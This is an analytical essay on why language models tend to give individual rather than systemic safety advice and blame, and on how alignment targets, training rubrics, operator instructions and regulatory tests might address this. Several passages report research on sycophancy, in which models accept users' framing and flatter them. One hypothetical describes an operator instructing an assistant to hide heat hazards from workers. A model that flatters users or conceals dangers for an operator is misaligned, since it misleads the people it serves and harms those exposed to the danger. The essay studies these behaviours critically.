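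GPT-3.5 aimed to eliminate the hazard in 55% of its product safety measures, while only 10% of the hospital's actions were strong, but these figures are not comparable, so they don't show that models do better. The coders used different scales. A manufacturer can redesign a hammer before selling it, while a hospital has to change a building already in use and a staff already at work. A model can also recommend a redesign without consequences for itself, whereas a hospital committee knows that somebody will check whether it followed through. The low completion rate for strong actions suggests that some of ChatGPT's bolder ideas would not have been carried out either.

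The clearest evidence that models do worse than people comes from relationship advice, where models recognised harm and recommended leaving about half as often as people on a forum did. This shows that models are cautious about recommending drastic steps, but not that they overlook employers or governments, which people on the forum rarely mentioned either.

The evidence fits a habit that models share with people better than a fault found only in models. Models can look beyond the individual when asked to redesign a product or investigate an incident, but when a member of the public asks for tips, they often produce the kind that people have published for decades. This is an inference from studies that measured other things. A direct test would give models the same descriptions that the hospital's investigators had and ask raters to grade both sets of actions without knowing which were which.

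Even that test would provide little evidence about the public. A tired machine operator who decides not to ask a chatbot might ask a colleague, search the web or ask nobody, but won't consult a hospital committee. None of these studies measured how often a colleague would have advised telling the supervisor.

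## Where an individual framing could come from

If models tend to give individual advice, as people do, they may have learned it from what people write. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but is not yet a reliable assistant. Further training teaches it to answer questions, and usually includes preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that human or automated raters prefer. An individual framing could enter at either stage. It could also arise when somebody asks a question without saying who they are or what they control.

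Researchers have evidence for parts of each explanation but have not shown that any explanation caused the answers in the 2023 ChatGPT study or in Oguz's thesis. Advice and blame may also have different causes.

### Crash reports in the news

News reports are a likely source of individual blame. *Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting* (Ralph, Iacobucci and colleagues, 2019) analysed 200 local US articles from February and March 2018, half about pedestrian crashes and half about cyclist crashes. Only 6% mainly connected the crash to other crashes and to wider causes, rather than treating it as an isolated event. Road design came up in 7%, usually in passing, and no article quoted a planner, traffic engineer or similar expert. Almost all the information came from the police.

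About a third of the articles implied that the victim could have avoided the crash, for example by using a crosswalk. No article that placed a victim outside a marked crosswalk gave the distance to the nearest one. That share of a third is uncertain because the four coders often disagreed about whether an article contained such a statement. The sample may also be unrepresentative, but the figures for road design and wider causes are so low that moderate errors would not change the conclusion. Ralph and colleagues attribute the coverage to short deadlines, inexperienced reporters and reliance on police reports, and see no intention to victimise anyone.

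The same team, led by Tara Goddard, then tested how wording affects readers. According to Jalopnik's *Words Apparently Matter When It Comes To Car Crashes*, 999 people each read one of three accounts of a crash involving a pedestrian. One focused on the pedestrian and mentioned dark clothing, and another focused on the driver. The third was similar to the second but added a paragraph about rising pedestrian deaths on a fast road with few streetlights.

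Nira (2020) reports in *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* that focusing on the driver reduced blame for the victim and increased it for the driver. Hannigan (2021) reports in *Research*, a Rutgers University news item, that the added context moved blame from the pedestrian to features of the road. It also raised support for infrastructure changes to 93.4%, compared with 85.3% for the pedestrian-focused account and 85.2% for the driver-focused one. Wording alone changed which person readers blamed but had almost no effect on their support for infrastructure changes.

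Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people, who divided 100% of the responsibility among the driver, the pedestrian and anything else.

| Readers' answers | Usual wording | Driver-focused wording | Driver-focused wording with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's responsibility | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Pedestrian's responsibility | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
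| Other responsibility | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Support a campaign on crossing safely | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| Support more police checks | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Support safer street design | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

The effect on blame is clear, but the effect on remedies is weaker than in the American study. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola conclude that context increased support for structural measures, but the rise for street design was not statistically significant in their test. The fall in support for the pedestrian campaign was significant. The version with context also left out a claim that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian, and it explained that the pedestrian was crossing between a bus stop and a pharmacy. Those edits may account for some of the change in blame.

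Readers of the usual wording gave about 92% of the responsibility to the two people in the story. Readers who learned that the street had no pedestrian crossing and that drivers often sped there still gave them 88%. Most people evidently hold individuals responsible when they read a short crash report. The models may have done the same with Oguz's equally short reports of private trips.

That effect would come from the question, whatever the model had learned in training. Crash reports in the training text could have strengthened it, but none of these studies tested a model. The details also fit imperfectly, because American reporting tends to shift blame from drivers to pedestrians and cyclists, and a model that absorbed this tendency might excuse drivers. Only the reports' lack of context applies easily to a single car hitting a tree.

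### Guidance written for individuals

Public health guidance, unlike crash reports, could explain why a model tells a tired worker to take breaks, because authorities write much of it for individuals. In the study by Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues, the air pollution expert suggested that ChatGPT left out political pressure because health authorities seldom recommend it, perhaps because it is politically sensitive. Academics and non-governmental organisations do raise it. For example, the European Respiratory Society and an association of environmental epidemiologists jointly urged nations to adopt ambitious air quality policies. But their statement addresses governments, and a question from a runner with asthma is much more like those covered in a patient leaflet.

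Several other experts also thought that ChatGPT repeated whatever advice was most common. It listed measures against falls roughly in order of how often they appear in guidelines. Its answer about phones and driving singled out texting, which has been studied the most, although the main danger is looking away from the road for any reason. Its advice on drowning suited wealthy countries with home pools, but most drownings happen in poorer countries, often in open water.

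This explanation also covers ChatGPT's advice to put barriers around water, since guidance on child drowning recommends them too. A model that repeats common advice would suggest physical measures only on subjects where public guidance does, and personal care on the rest. This explanation accounts for more of the nine cases than any other.

The evidence is still informal, since the expert on falls judged how similar the order was without reporting a count or a correlation. Advice that is given often may also be effective, so a model that ranked measures by effectiveness could produce a similar list.

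The paper's explanation of the fatigue case is less convincing, and chance is at least as good an explanation. The paper suggests that "sleepy" belongs more to medical writing and "fatigue" to health and safety, and that each literature shaped the tone of the answer. This could explain the more urgent reply to "sleepy", but not why only "sleepy" produced the advice to contact a supervisor. One would expect such advice from health and safety writing, and therefore in the reply to "fatigue".

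### Human habits of judgement

Text also contains people's judgements about one another, and psychologists have described two biases that would favour individual blame. The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and underestimate the effect of their situation. Somebody who sees a colleague trip over a cable may think the colleague is clumsy without asking why the cable was there. Belief in a just world is the belief that people generally get what they deserve. It can make someone else's injury less frightening, because people who blame the victim's carelessness can believe that being careful will keep them safe. A model trained on millions of such judgements might reproduce them even though it has no need for that reassurance.

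Tests of models partly support this idea. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about how much responsibility or blame a person deserved. The models partly agreed with human judgements, and larger models agreed more. Two psychology experts supplied the human judgements, and the researchers kept only the questions on which both experts gave the same answer.

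Yu and colleagues also looked inside models for five factors that affect human blame, including whether somebody could have prevented the harm and whether they had a duty to. They detected some of the factors in the models' internal activity, and altering them changed the models' judgements in the direction expected from human psychology. These factors do not always favour blaming the individual. An employer who sets a 16-hour shift has both the power and the duty to prevent exhaustion, which may be why Oguz's models blamed the company for every fatigue crash at work. But the benchmark did not compare individual causes with systemic ones.

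*Talent or Luck?* (2025) comes closer to that comparison. It tested whether three models attributed people's successes and failures to internal causes or to external ones such as luck and task difficulty. The larger models tended to give internal explanations and the smallest gave more external ones, but the results varied with the scenario and with the person's gender, race, religion and nationality. Three models are too few to establish an effect of model size. Luck is also a poor proxy for the role of an employer or a road authority, because it can't be regulated.

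The most detailed comparison with people concerns driverless cars. In earlier experiments, people judged machines more harshly than human drivers for the same harm. In 2023, Chu, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this asymmetry (*Road Rage Against the Machine*, 2026). When they repeated a Chinese experiment about a partly automated car, GPT-4 rated blame at 9.01 out of 10 for the machine and its manufacturer and 8.30 for the human driver, compared with 7.92 and 7.42 from people in the original experiment. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

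That experiment might have been in the models' training text, so Chu and colleagues wrote a new scenario. In it, a car suddenly changes lane, and a vehicle working for a supermarket chain swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. They presented the scenario to 259 people in China and ran 234 chats with each model.

| Who judged | Blame for human driver | Blame for automated vehicle and its manufacturer | Difference |
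|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 |

All three models blamed the machine more, and GPT-4's gap was about twice as large as people's. Since the scenario was new, the models can't have copied answers to it, but they could still have learned a general suspicion of driverless cars from other text.

Models and people may also reach similar judgements for different reasons. Earlier researchers had suggested that people judge machines harshly because machine-caused harm feels worse or seems more intentional. Chu and colleagues doubt that a model has feelings that could drive its judgements. In another of their experiments, both models rated a driverless car's actions as less intentional than a human driver's in most scenarios, the opposite of what people had said. The reasons the models gave did not establish what caused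 their ratings, since a model can produce a plausible reason after the fact.

Another explanation is that the comparison was uneven. In the repeated Chinese experiment and the new scenario, the researchers asked about the machine together with its manufacturer, but about the human driver alone. A company that designs a car has more control over its behaviour than a driver has over a sudden swerve by someone else. When the researchers asked about the driverless car without its manufacturer, the models tended to rate it as less responsible than a human driver, and their explanations sometimes assigned part of the responsibility to developers and operators. The study therefore shows that models can have the same asymmetry in blame as people, but it is poor evidence that they are biased towards blaming individuals. In the supermarket scenario, GPT-4 was more lenient towards the individual driver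 than people were.

### Answers that raters prefer

In preference training, raters typically compare two answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. A worker who asks about heat may prefer a list of things to do today over an explanation of the employer's duties. If raters share that preference, the model will learn to give such lists. This is plausible, but the available studies of preference training concern sycophancy (excessive agreement with or flattery of the user) and did not test whether raters prefer advice because the user can act on it.

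Models tend to accept the way a user describes a problem. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with people on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of answers, compared with 60% for people. In 53% of answers, they suggested only ways of coping or thinking that would not materially change the user's situation, compared with 17% for people. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators more than 83% of the time.

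In one request, a longboarder wanted to become more fearless after some bad falls and nearly getting hit by a car. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence, while a human reply challenged the request and called fear a valuable friend. High job demands were similarly treated as a given in the 2023 study's burnout question. A model that accepts those demands will suggest relaxation and time management, while one that questions them might ask who set the workload.

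But challenging the user's framing doesn't necessarily produce systemic advice. The reply to the longboarder mentioned neither the driver nor the road. Cheng and colleagues' example of an answer that would change the user's situation is advice to leave a partner, which is also an individual action.

Cheng and colleagues also examined preference datasets, the rated answers that developers use in training, and found that they reward socially sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and argues that users' positive feedback can amplify this tendency. Preference training is therefore a credible cause of models accepting the user's framing, though neither study examined safety advice.

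Sycophancy should have the opposite effect on blame, because a model that flatters its users will rarely tell them that an injury was their own fault. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a user had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. A human commenter held the user responsible, while GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and shifted the blame to the park, calling it unfortunate that no bins were provided. Preference training could lead a model to give the asker more individual advice but less individual blame. The crashes in Oguz's study do not test this, because they involved strangers rather than users the model might flatter.

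Some of what researchers measure as sycophancy may be good manners. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found that answers classified as more sycophantic were also more receptive, meaning that they engaged with the other person's view in a way that helps people talk across disagreements. When two answers had equivalent substance, participants preferred the more receptive one and thought users would be more likely to listen to it. This is a strong objection to counting warmth as a fault. It has less force against the figures for framing and coping, which concern what the answer recommends, because a model can sympathise with an overworked employee and still mention staffing.

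How much framing matters probably depends on the wording and the model. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy was higher for statements than for questions, and higher in the first person. The 2023 requests were first-person questions, so the question form would lower sycophancy while the first person would raise it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists earlier findings that sycophancy varies by model, language and topic. Current models may therefore accept a user's framing more or less often than the eight that Cheng and colleagues tested.

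### Gaps in the question

A model may also give individual advice because the question leaves out the asker's role. If the model answers as though the asker were a private individual with no authority over others, it will mostly suggest personal precautions.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, studied a similar gap, prompts that leave out the country. They wrote 60 prompts on topics such as taxes, labour protections and public services, including "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a place. They gave each prompt to seven models in English and Chinese, under three sets of instructions, and an annotator classified all 2,520 answers by the country whose rules each answer assumed.

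With no added instructions, the four US-developed models assumed US rules in 29.2% of answers to English prompts. Most of their other answers compared countries or stayed general. When told to give only one answer, they assumed US rules in 69.6% of answers. With that same instruction, the seven models overall assumed US rules in 74.5% of answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts. Every model, American or Chinese, leaned towards US rules in English and Chinese rules in Chinese.

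The prompts were short phrases rather than realistic requests for help, so the percentages are weak evidence about everyday use. But they show that a default can stay mostly hidden until a question requires a single answer. Oguz's request to name the party "most responsible" also required one.

Not knowing the user's country could also affect a model's safety advice directly. Rights such as California's cool-down rest don't apply everywhere, so a cautious model might leave out the employer's legal duties. Wang and Suresh did not test this.

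They also could not tell where the defaults came from. English text on the web may mention income tax mostly alongside US agencies, which would make US rules the most likely continuation. US-based raters and product teams may have reinforced the tendency. Translation differences and hidden developer instructions could also contribute. It is similarly unclear why a model would assume its user is an individual with little power.

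### Tests that could separate the causes

The simplest test is to ask a model about heat in a warehouse with no further details, then ask again after adding "I work there", "I manage the site" or the name of a country. If the question without details produced the same advice as the worker's, and the manager's question produced mostly engineering controls, the model was probably answering as if the user were an ordinary worker. This would identify the default but not explain how the model acquired it.

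Comparing a base model with its trained version would help show where an individual framing comes from. A base model continues documents, so a researcher could give it the opening of a page on staying safe in a hot warehouse and collect many continuations. If most of the measures in them were already aimed at the worker, the training text would be enough to explain the framing. If the share of such measures rose only after preference training, the raters' choices would be the likelier cause. The openings would need to vary, because one that resembled a public leaflet would tend to produce personal tips, while one that resembled an employer's manual would tend to produce measures such as ventilation. The researcher could also test a version from just before preference training, since earlier training on answering questions could itself produce an individual framing.

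Researchers could also examine the raters' choices directly, using pairs of answers to safety questions that match in length, accuracy and tone. One answer in each pair would list only personal precautions, and the other would also name an employer's duty. If raters consistently preferred the answers that listed only personal precautions, preference training would tend to reinforce the individual framing.

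Tracing answers to training documents would test the idea that models repeat common advice, but developers of commercial models rarely release their full training text. Even with access to it, finding a leaflet with the same advice would show only that the model could have learned the advice there. The advice to drink water in the heat appears on thousands of pages, so removing any one of them would probably not change the model's answer.

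Changing the mix of training text would give stronger evidence, because it alters the suspected cause. A researcher could train two small models on the same material, except that one received employers' safety manuals and accident investigations in place of some public leaflets. Both would then get the same further training and the same questions. A second pair could differ only in whether their crash reports included facts about the road, to test whether those facts affect how the models assign blame. Small models are affordable to train, but the results may not hold for larger ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers about the partly automated car even though the same company built both.

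## Whether alignment targets should include a systemic view of harm

Developers could try to change an individual framing without first finding its cause, by describing the answers they want and training models to give them. A description of intended behaviour is called an alignment target. Published examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Oguz wants developers to build models that apply consistent principles of safety analysis. These documents are the obvious place to state such principles, but whether developers should do so is partly a political question.

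### What the developers' documents ask for

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI organised the new version around five values. The second column below follows the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and the third shows how each value might apply to a worker who asks about heat in a warehouse.

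| Value | What it means | How it might apply in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them | The worker wants to get through the shift, so practical steps matter most |
| Minimising harm | Respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions | A list of drinking tips could give false confidence in a dangerous building |
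| Honesty and transparency | Being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | The model should not present water as sufficient |
| Human agency | Strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act | Knowing who controls the heat helps the worker decide what to ask for |
| Care | Attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms | Safety officers would start with the building |

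A model could use these values to defend either a narrow or a broad answer. The reference to professional norms comes closest to the hierarchy of controls, which is a norm among safety professionals. But a nurse who advises a patient about heat is also following professional norms, and would probably start by telling the patient to drink water.

The Spec's guidance on autonomy and completeness also supports both sides. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model risks paternalism if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In the same passage, OpenAI tells the model to consider how the user might respond to "relevant information" and "overlooked consequences", as when a user might regret sending an angry email. An employer's power to cool a building could count as relevant information, but that is an interpretation.

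According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company expanded its guidance on users' wellbeing in October 2025 to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added a section on supporting people's connections to the wider world. In December 2025, it added principles for teenage users that encourage models to involve parents and other trusted adults. This guidance covers people other than the user, but mainly as sources of support. A tired machine operator's supervisor can offer support, but may also have written the roster that caused the fatigue.

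One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) is to prevent the company's models from causing serious harm to users or others. That goal would cover a model that helped a manager hide a heat hazard, but it doesn't obviously require a model to tell workers about their manager's duties.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes answering politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

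Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as one that emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic writes in *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) that it hopes to help models "embody the best in humanity". Good character alone would not determine the warehouse answer, since a kind and honest person might talk about water, the roof or both. A systemic view would therefore probably appear as a rule in OpenAI's document, and in Anthropic's as an account of what a thoughtful adviser notices.

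### The case for a systemic rule

Supporters can cite the injury data, which suggest that physical changes work better than teaching and reminders. A model that ordered its advice by effectiveness would usually put physical changes first. But the data would not justify requiring models to list all five levels of the hierarchy for every hazard. The data also concern measures that people carried out, whereas a model's advice about ventilation has no effect until someone acts on it.

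That objection is weaker for a model than for a single adviser, because a popular model gives similar advice to many people. Suppose 100,000 warehouse workers ask about heat in one summer, and one in 200 passes on a suggestion to close the hottest platform. Employers would receive 500 such requests, and some would probably agree. The other workers would each have read one extra sentence.

Supporters also argue that because so many people use language models, the models could influence whom or what people blame for harm. Someone who reads all summer that heat safety is a matter of drinking water and taking breaks may come to see heat illness as a personal failing. The experiments with crash reports make this plausible, but each reader saw only one report, so months of advice from a chatbot could have a larger effect or none at all.

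Scale is also a reason for caution, because a model whose rule led it to exaggerate what employers can do would repeat that exaggeration in every conversation about work. A developer that adopted the rule to change public opinion would be using its product for a political purpose, even if the new opinion were correct. This would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position that models should not pursue social benefit on their own initiative. Accuracy is a better reason for a systemic rule, since an answer that leaves the worker with a false belief about the danger is poor even if nobody else reads it.

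### Politics, advocacy and negligence

Opponents can reply that choosing between regulation and personal responsibility is partly political, so a model that always recommended regulation would be taking a side. Two people can agree on every injury statistic and still disagree about a federal heat rule because they differ on who should pay for cooling or how far government should direct private companies.

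But a systemic rule doesn't have to require that. Discussions of a hot warehouse tend to combine several claims, only some of which are political.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the building protects workers more dependably than telling them to drink | Factual | Evidence about temperature, illness and behaviour |
| California requires employers to adopt feasible engineering controls first | Factual, about the law | The text of the state's heat standard |
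| The federal government should require the same | Political | Evidence about costs and effects, and a judgement about who should bear them |
| The employer is to blame for a worker's collapse | Moral, and perhaps legal | What the employer knew, did and owed the worker |

The first claim can be true whether or not the third is. For example, a machine guard can prevent more injuries than a warning sign even if the law should not require the guard, perhaps because the machine is rarely used and the guard costs more than the machine. A model can state the comparison without taking a position on the law.

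The separation isn't perfect, because a model still has to choose which facts to mention, and a list of true statements about employers' failures can serve as propaganda. To be even-handed, a model therefore has to report evidence for individual measures as readily as evidence for systemic ones. For example, the Swedish telephone company's driver training reduced accidents, and an answer about work driving that left it out would be as selective as one that left out the roster.

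Opponents can also object that users asked for help rather than advocacy. A worker who wants to get through a shift has not asked for a lecture on labour law, and OpenAI's warning about paternalism applies to a model that decides the worker ought to care about labour law. This is a good argument against telling people to campaign, but a weaker one against telling them who controls a danger, because that information helps them decide what to do.

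The most serious objection is that a systemic view could excuse negligence. A model that had learned always to overlook individual fault would be no more accurate than one that always blamed individuals. Suppose a supervisor locks the warehouse's cool room because workers spend too long there, and one of them then collapses. An answer that spread responsibility over the roof, the weather and the missing federal rule would sound systemic but excuse the supervisor. A similar answer could excuse a driver who was racing on a public road.

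Developers could meet this objection by limiting the rule to prevention. Many hospitals make a similar distinction when they reserve root cause analysis for events they do not consider blameworthy. A model could then recommend a cool room that nobody can lock during working hours, and still name the supervisor when asked who was at fault.

### Stating the facts, then helping

A middle position is that models should state as fact which control is most effective and who can provide it, then help with what the user can do. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay about the 2024 version, made a related proposal that, on political and moral topics, a model should be acutely aware of the difference between facts and values instead of just presenting "both sides".

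The model often has too little information to identify the most effective control. In the warehouse, that might be insulation, air conditioning or moving the stock off the upper platform. The rule could ask only for a measure that is clearly better than the user's own precautions. This would also exclude trivial cases, such as someone hiking alone in the desert, who can do more for their own safety that afternoon than any park authority could.

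A model can also name the wrong provider. If the employer rents the building, for example, the owner controls the roof. If the worker hasn't named the country, the model can't determine what the law requires and may be wrong even about who usually pays. Words such as "usually" help, as does offering to look up the rules if the worker says where the warehouse is.

Critics might add that the statement "your employer can cool the building" is not neutral, because it suggests that the employer should. It probably does suggest that, but withholding a true and useful fact to stop somebody from drawing a conclusion would also be a political choice, and a more paternalistic one.

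### Three rules and their answers

A developer could turn each position into a short rule. The rule for the first might be "When someone asks how to prevent harm, list measures that change the hazard before measures that depend on the person at risk, and say which organisation is responsible for each." Under this rule, the warehouse worker might receive the following answer.

> Your employer should deal with the heat at its source by closing the upper platform, insulating the roof and installing air conditioning. Management should also start shifts earlier and lengthen breaks. Until then, drink often, rest somewhere cool and watch for signs of heat stroke.

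This order suits the warehouse's owner but not the worker, who has to read to the last sentence to find usable advice. The rule also shifted the model's answer from what the employer can do to what it "should" do, even though the model had no information about the building or what the company had already tried.

The opposing rule might be: "Answer the question the user asked. Recommend what the user can do, and discuss the duties of employers or governments only if asked."

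> Drink water often, before you feel thirsty. Wear light clothing, take your breaks somewhere cool, and get help at once if you or a colleague becomes confused or starts slurring words.

The rule is brief and practical, but it falls short even by its own standard. A worker can ask for a cool-down rest, and in California has a right to one. But a worker who has never heard of that right won't ask about it. The rule would work better if "what the user can do" explicitly included asking others to act.

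A middle rule has to be longer, such as "If a measure would clearly reduce the danger more than the user's own precautions, say in a sentence what it is and who can usually provide it. Then help with what the user can do, including asking for that measure. In an emergency, give the urgent steps first. Do not argue for or against new laws unless the user asks."

> Cooling the building would protect you more reliably than anything you can do alone, but that is usually up to your employer or the building's owner. For today, drinking often and resting somewhere cool can help, and anyone who becomes confused needs help at once. You could also ask your supervisor for longer breaks while the heat lasts. If you tell me where you work, I can check whether you have a right to them.

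This answer is longer than the second but gives the worker two more things to do. Its opening sentence is the least urgent, so a model could reasonably move it to the end on a very hot day. The rule is also the hardest to apply, because the model has to judge how much a measure would help and whether the situation is an emergency.

The three rules differ less when the asker controls the hazard. Suppose the warehouse manager writes that a worker collapsed "because he didn't drink enough" and asks how to stop it happening again. Even the second rule would allow a model to recommend cooling, since the manager can arrange it. But none of the rules requires the model to question the manager's explanation, and a model that accepted it might recommend only reminders to drink. OpenAI's guidance on false or unsupported premises, clarified in August 2026, could cover that gap if the manager had no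 evidence about what the worker drank.

### A clause in the specification

The developer could write the middle rule directly into its alignment target. OpenAI would also have to decide how much authority to give the rule. Since September 2025, its levels of authority have been, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. According to Mowshowitz, users can explicitly override user-level principles, while guidelines are weak defaults that can give way without an explicit instruction.

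The rule fits best as a guideline. At root level, it might make a model mention building design to a paramedic who asked only how to cool a patient. As a guideline, it would be set aside when a worker writes, "They've already refused to fix the cooling, so just tell me what to bring." The essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* divides the specific rules in the February 2025 version into those for safety and those for performance. A rule about workplace hazards belongs with the performance rules because it concerns the quality of advice, even though it sounds like a safety rule.

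The clause may well have little effect. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Examples could help, but only if they are difficult enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An example about a boss who has disabled every fan would have the same problem. A better one would involve a small firm with a short lease, a landlord who won't insulate the roof and a worker who has already asked twice.

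The opposite failure is mentioning systemic causes too often. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to construct many kinds of synthetic training data. A single sentence about employers in the constitution could therefore influence many training examples, and a model might learn to mention employers even when someone asks about sunburn on a beach. Users may also find repeated mentions tiresome. OpenAI's March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant was meant to reduce unnecessary caveats, and a stock sentence about shared responsibility is the kind of caveat such an update would remove.

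A general clause might also not apply to the tools that safety officers use, if their companies choose specialised models for that work. Anthropic notes that some models it has built for specialised uses don't fully fit its constitution. Oguz suggests that safety analysis may need specialised systems instead of general-purpose ones, and cites ChatSOS as an example.

### A grading rubric in training

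A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a model's answers during training. It could award a point for naming a measure that changes the hazard, another for identifying who can provide it, and a third for advice the user can follow now. Such a rubric would affect behaviour more directly than a clause, because training would reward answers that met the criteria.

Including a systemic view in alignment targets could also teach models to use phrases such as "shared responsibility" without changing their advice, if graders give credit for the phrases. Oguz's results show that such language is a poor guide to what a model recommends. DeepSeek used systems-thinking language in 98.6% of its answers about prevention and GPT-4o in 85.4%, yet DeepSeek directed a slightly smaller share of its suggestions at parties other than the driver than GPT-4o did.

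A better rubric would give points for naming a specific measure, who could plausibly provide it, and why it suits the hazard, regardless of the vocabulary used. It should also include questions whose right answer contains no systemic measure, and deduct points when a model invents one. Graders would still need some knowledge of safety, because an unqualified grader might accept a poster campaign as a change to the hazard.

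Developers have good reason to publish any rubric that rewards systemic advice, because part of the dispute is political. If the rubric were private, outsiders who noticed a model giving more advice about employers could not tell whether the developer had chosen this or the model had picked it up from other training text. Anthropic makes a similar argument for publishing its constitution, which it says lets people see which of Claude's behaviours are intended.

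### An operator's instruction

Operators are the companies and organisations that build products on an AI company's model, and they can give it standing instructions. OpenAI calls them developers and lets them direct their applications within limits that it sets. Operators often have information that a general chatbot lacks. A warehouse company could tell its assistant where the cool room is, which supervisor can approve a longer break, and that the user works on the upper platform. A union could give its assistant the terms of the contract.

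The danger is that whoever deploys the assistant may have a conflict of interest. The warehouse company benefits if workers see heat as something to manage by drinking water, and it could instruct its assistant to give personal tips and send every question about cooling to a form that nobody reads. A union might have the opposite bias and tell its assistant to blame management for every injury. OpenAI ranks developer instructions above user instructions, so a worker might not be able to override either one.

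A developer could let operators add information about who controls a hazard but forbid them to conceal a serious danger from the people exposed to it. That restriction would need more authority than a guideline. It would be easier to defend politically than a general systemic rule, since people who disagree about regulation mostly agree that employers shouldn't hide dangers. This approach would do little for someone who uses a general chatbot directly, because no operator has told the model about that person's workplace.

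### A test before safety-critical use

Oguz proposes that regulators approve AI systems for safety-critical applications only after developers demonstrate "analytical consistency and independence." A test is useful because it measures what a model does instead of what its developer intended. OpenAI already does something similar voluntarily. It has used a set of prompts to test how well its models follow the Spec, and it could add safety questions to that set.

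It is hard to decide what should stay consistent. It would be a mistake to fail models for answering questions about prevention and blame differently, the inconsistency that Oguz criticises. A developer might pass such a test by training a model to answer both with "everyone shares responsibility", including in the locked cool room case.

A more useful test would hold the hazard constant and change details that shouldn't affect the advice. For example, it could repeat the 2023 question about operating machinery many times with each of the words "fatigued", "tired" and "sleepy". To pass, a model would have to suggest contacting a supervisor equally often for each word. The test could then change a detail that should affect the advice, such as whether the asker is a worker or the manager. Here the model would have to change its recommendations while giving the same facts about which controls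 are effective.

Setting a pass mark would also require a human baseline. Oguz recommends comparing models with human safety experts on identical scenarios, and repeating each scenario to check reliability, which limited time and resources prevented in the thesis. Without that comparison, a regulator could set the mark higher than hospitals' own investigators reach, leaving safety officers without a tool, or so low that any list mentioning an employer would pass.

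Test results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, less than ten months after Oguz collected its answers. A regulator would need to require a new test after each significant update, and companies would need to know which version their safety staff were using. Even a well-run approval scheme would cover only formal uses. It would probably not cover a warehouse worker who asks a free chatbot a safety question on a phone, although that worker's safety may depend on the answer.
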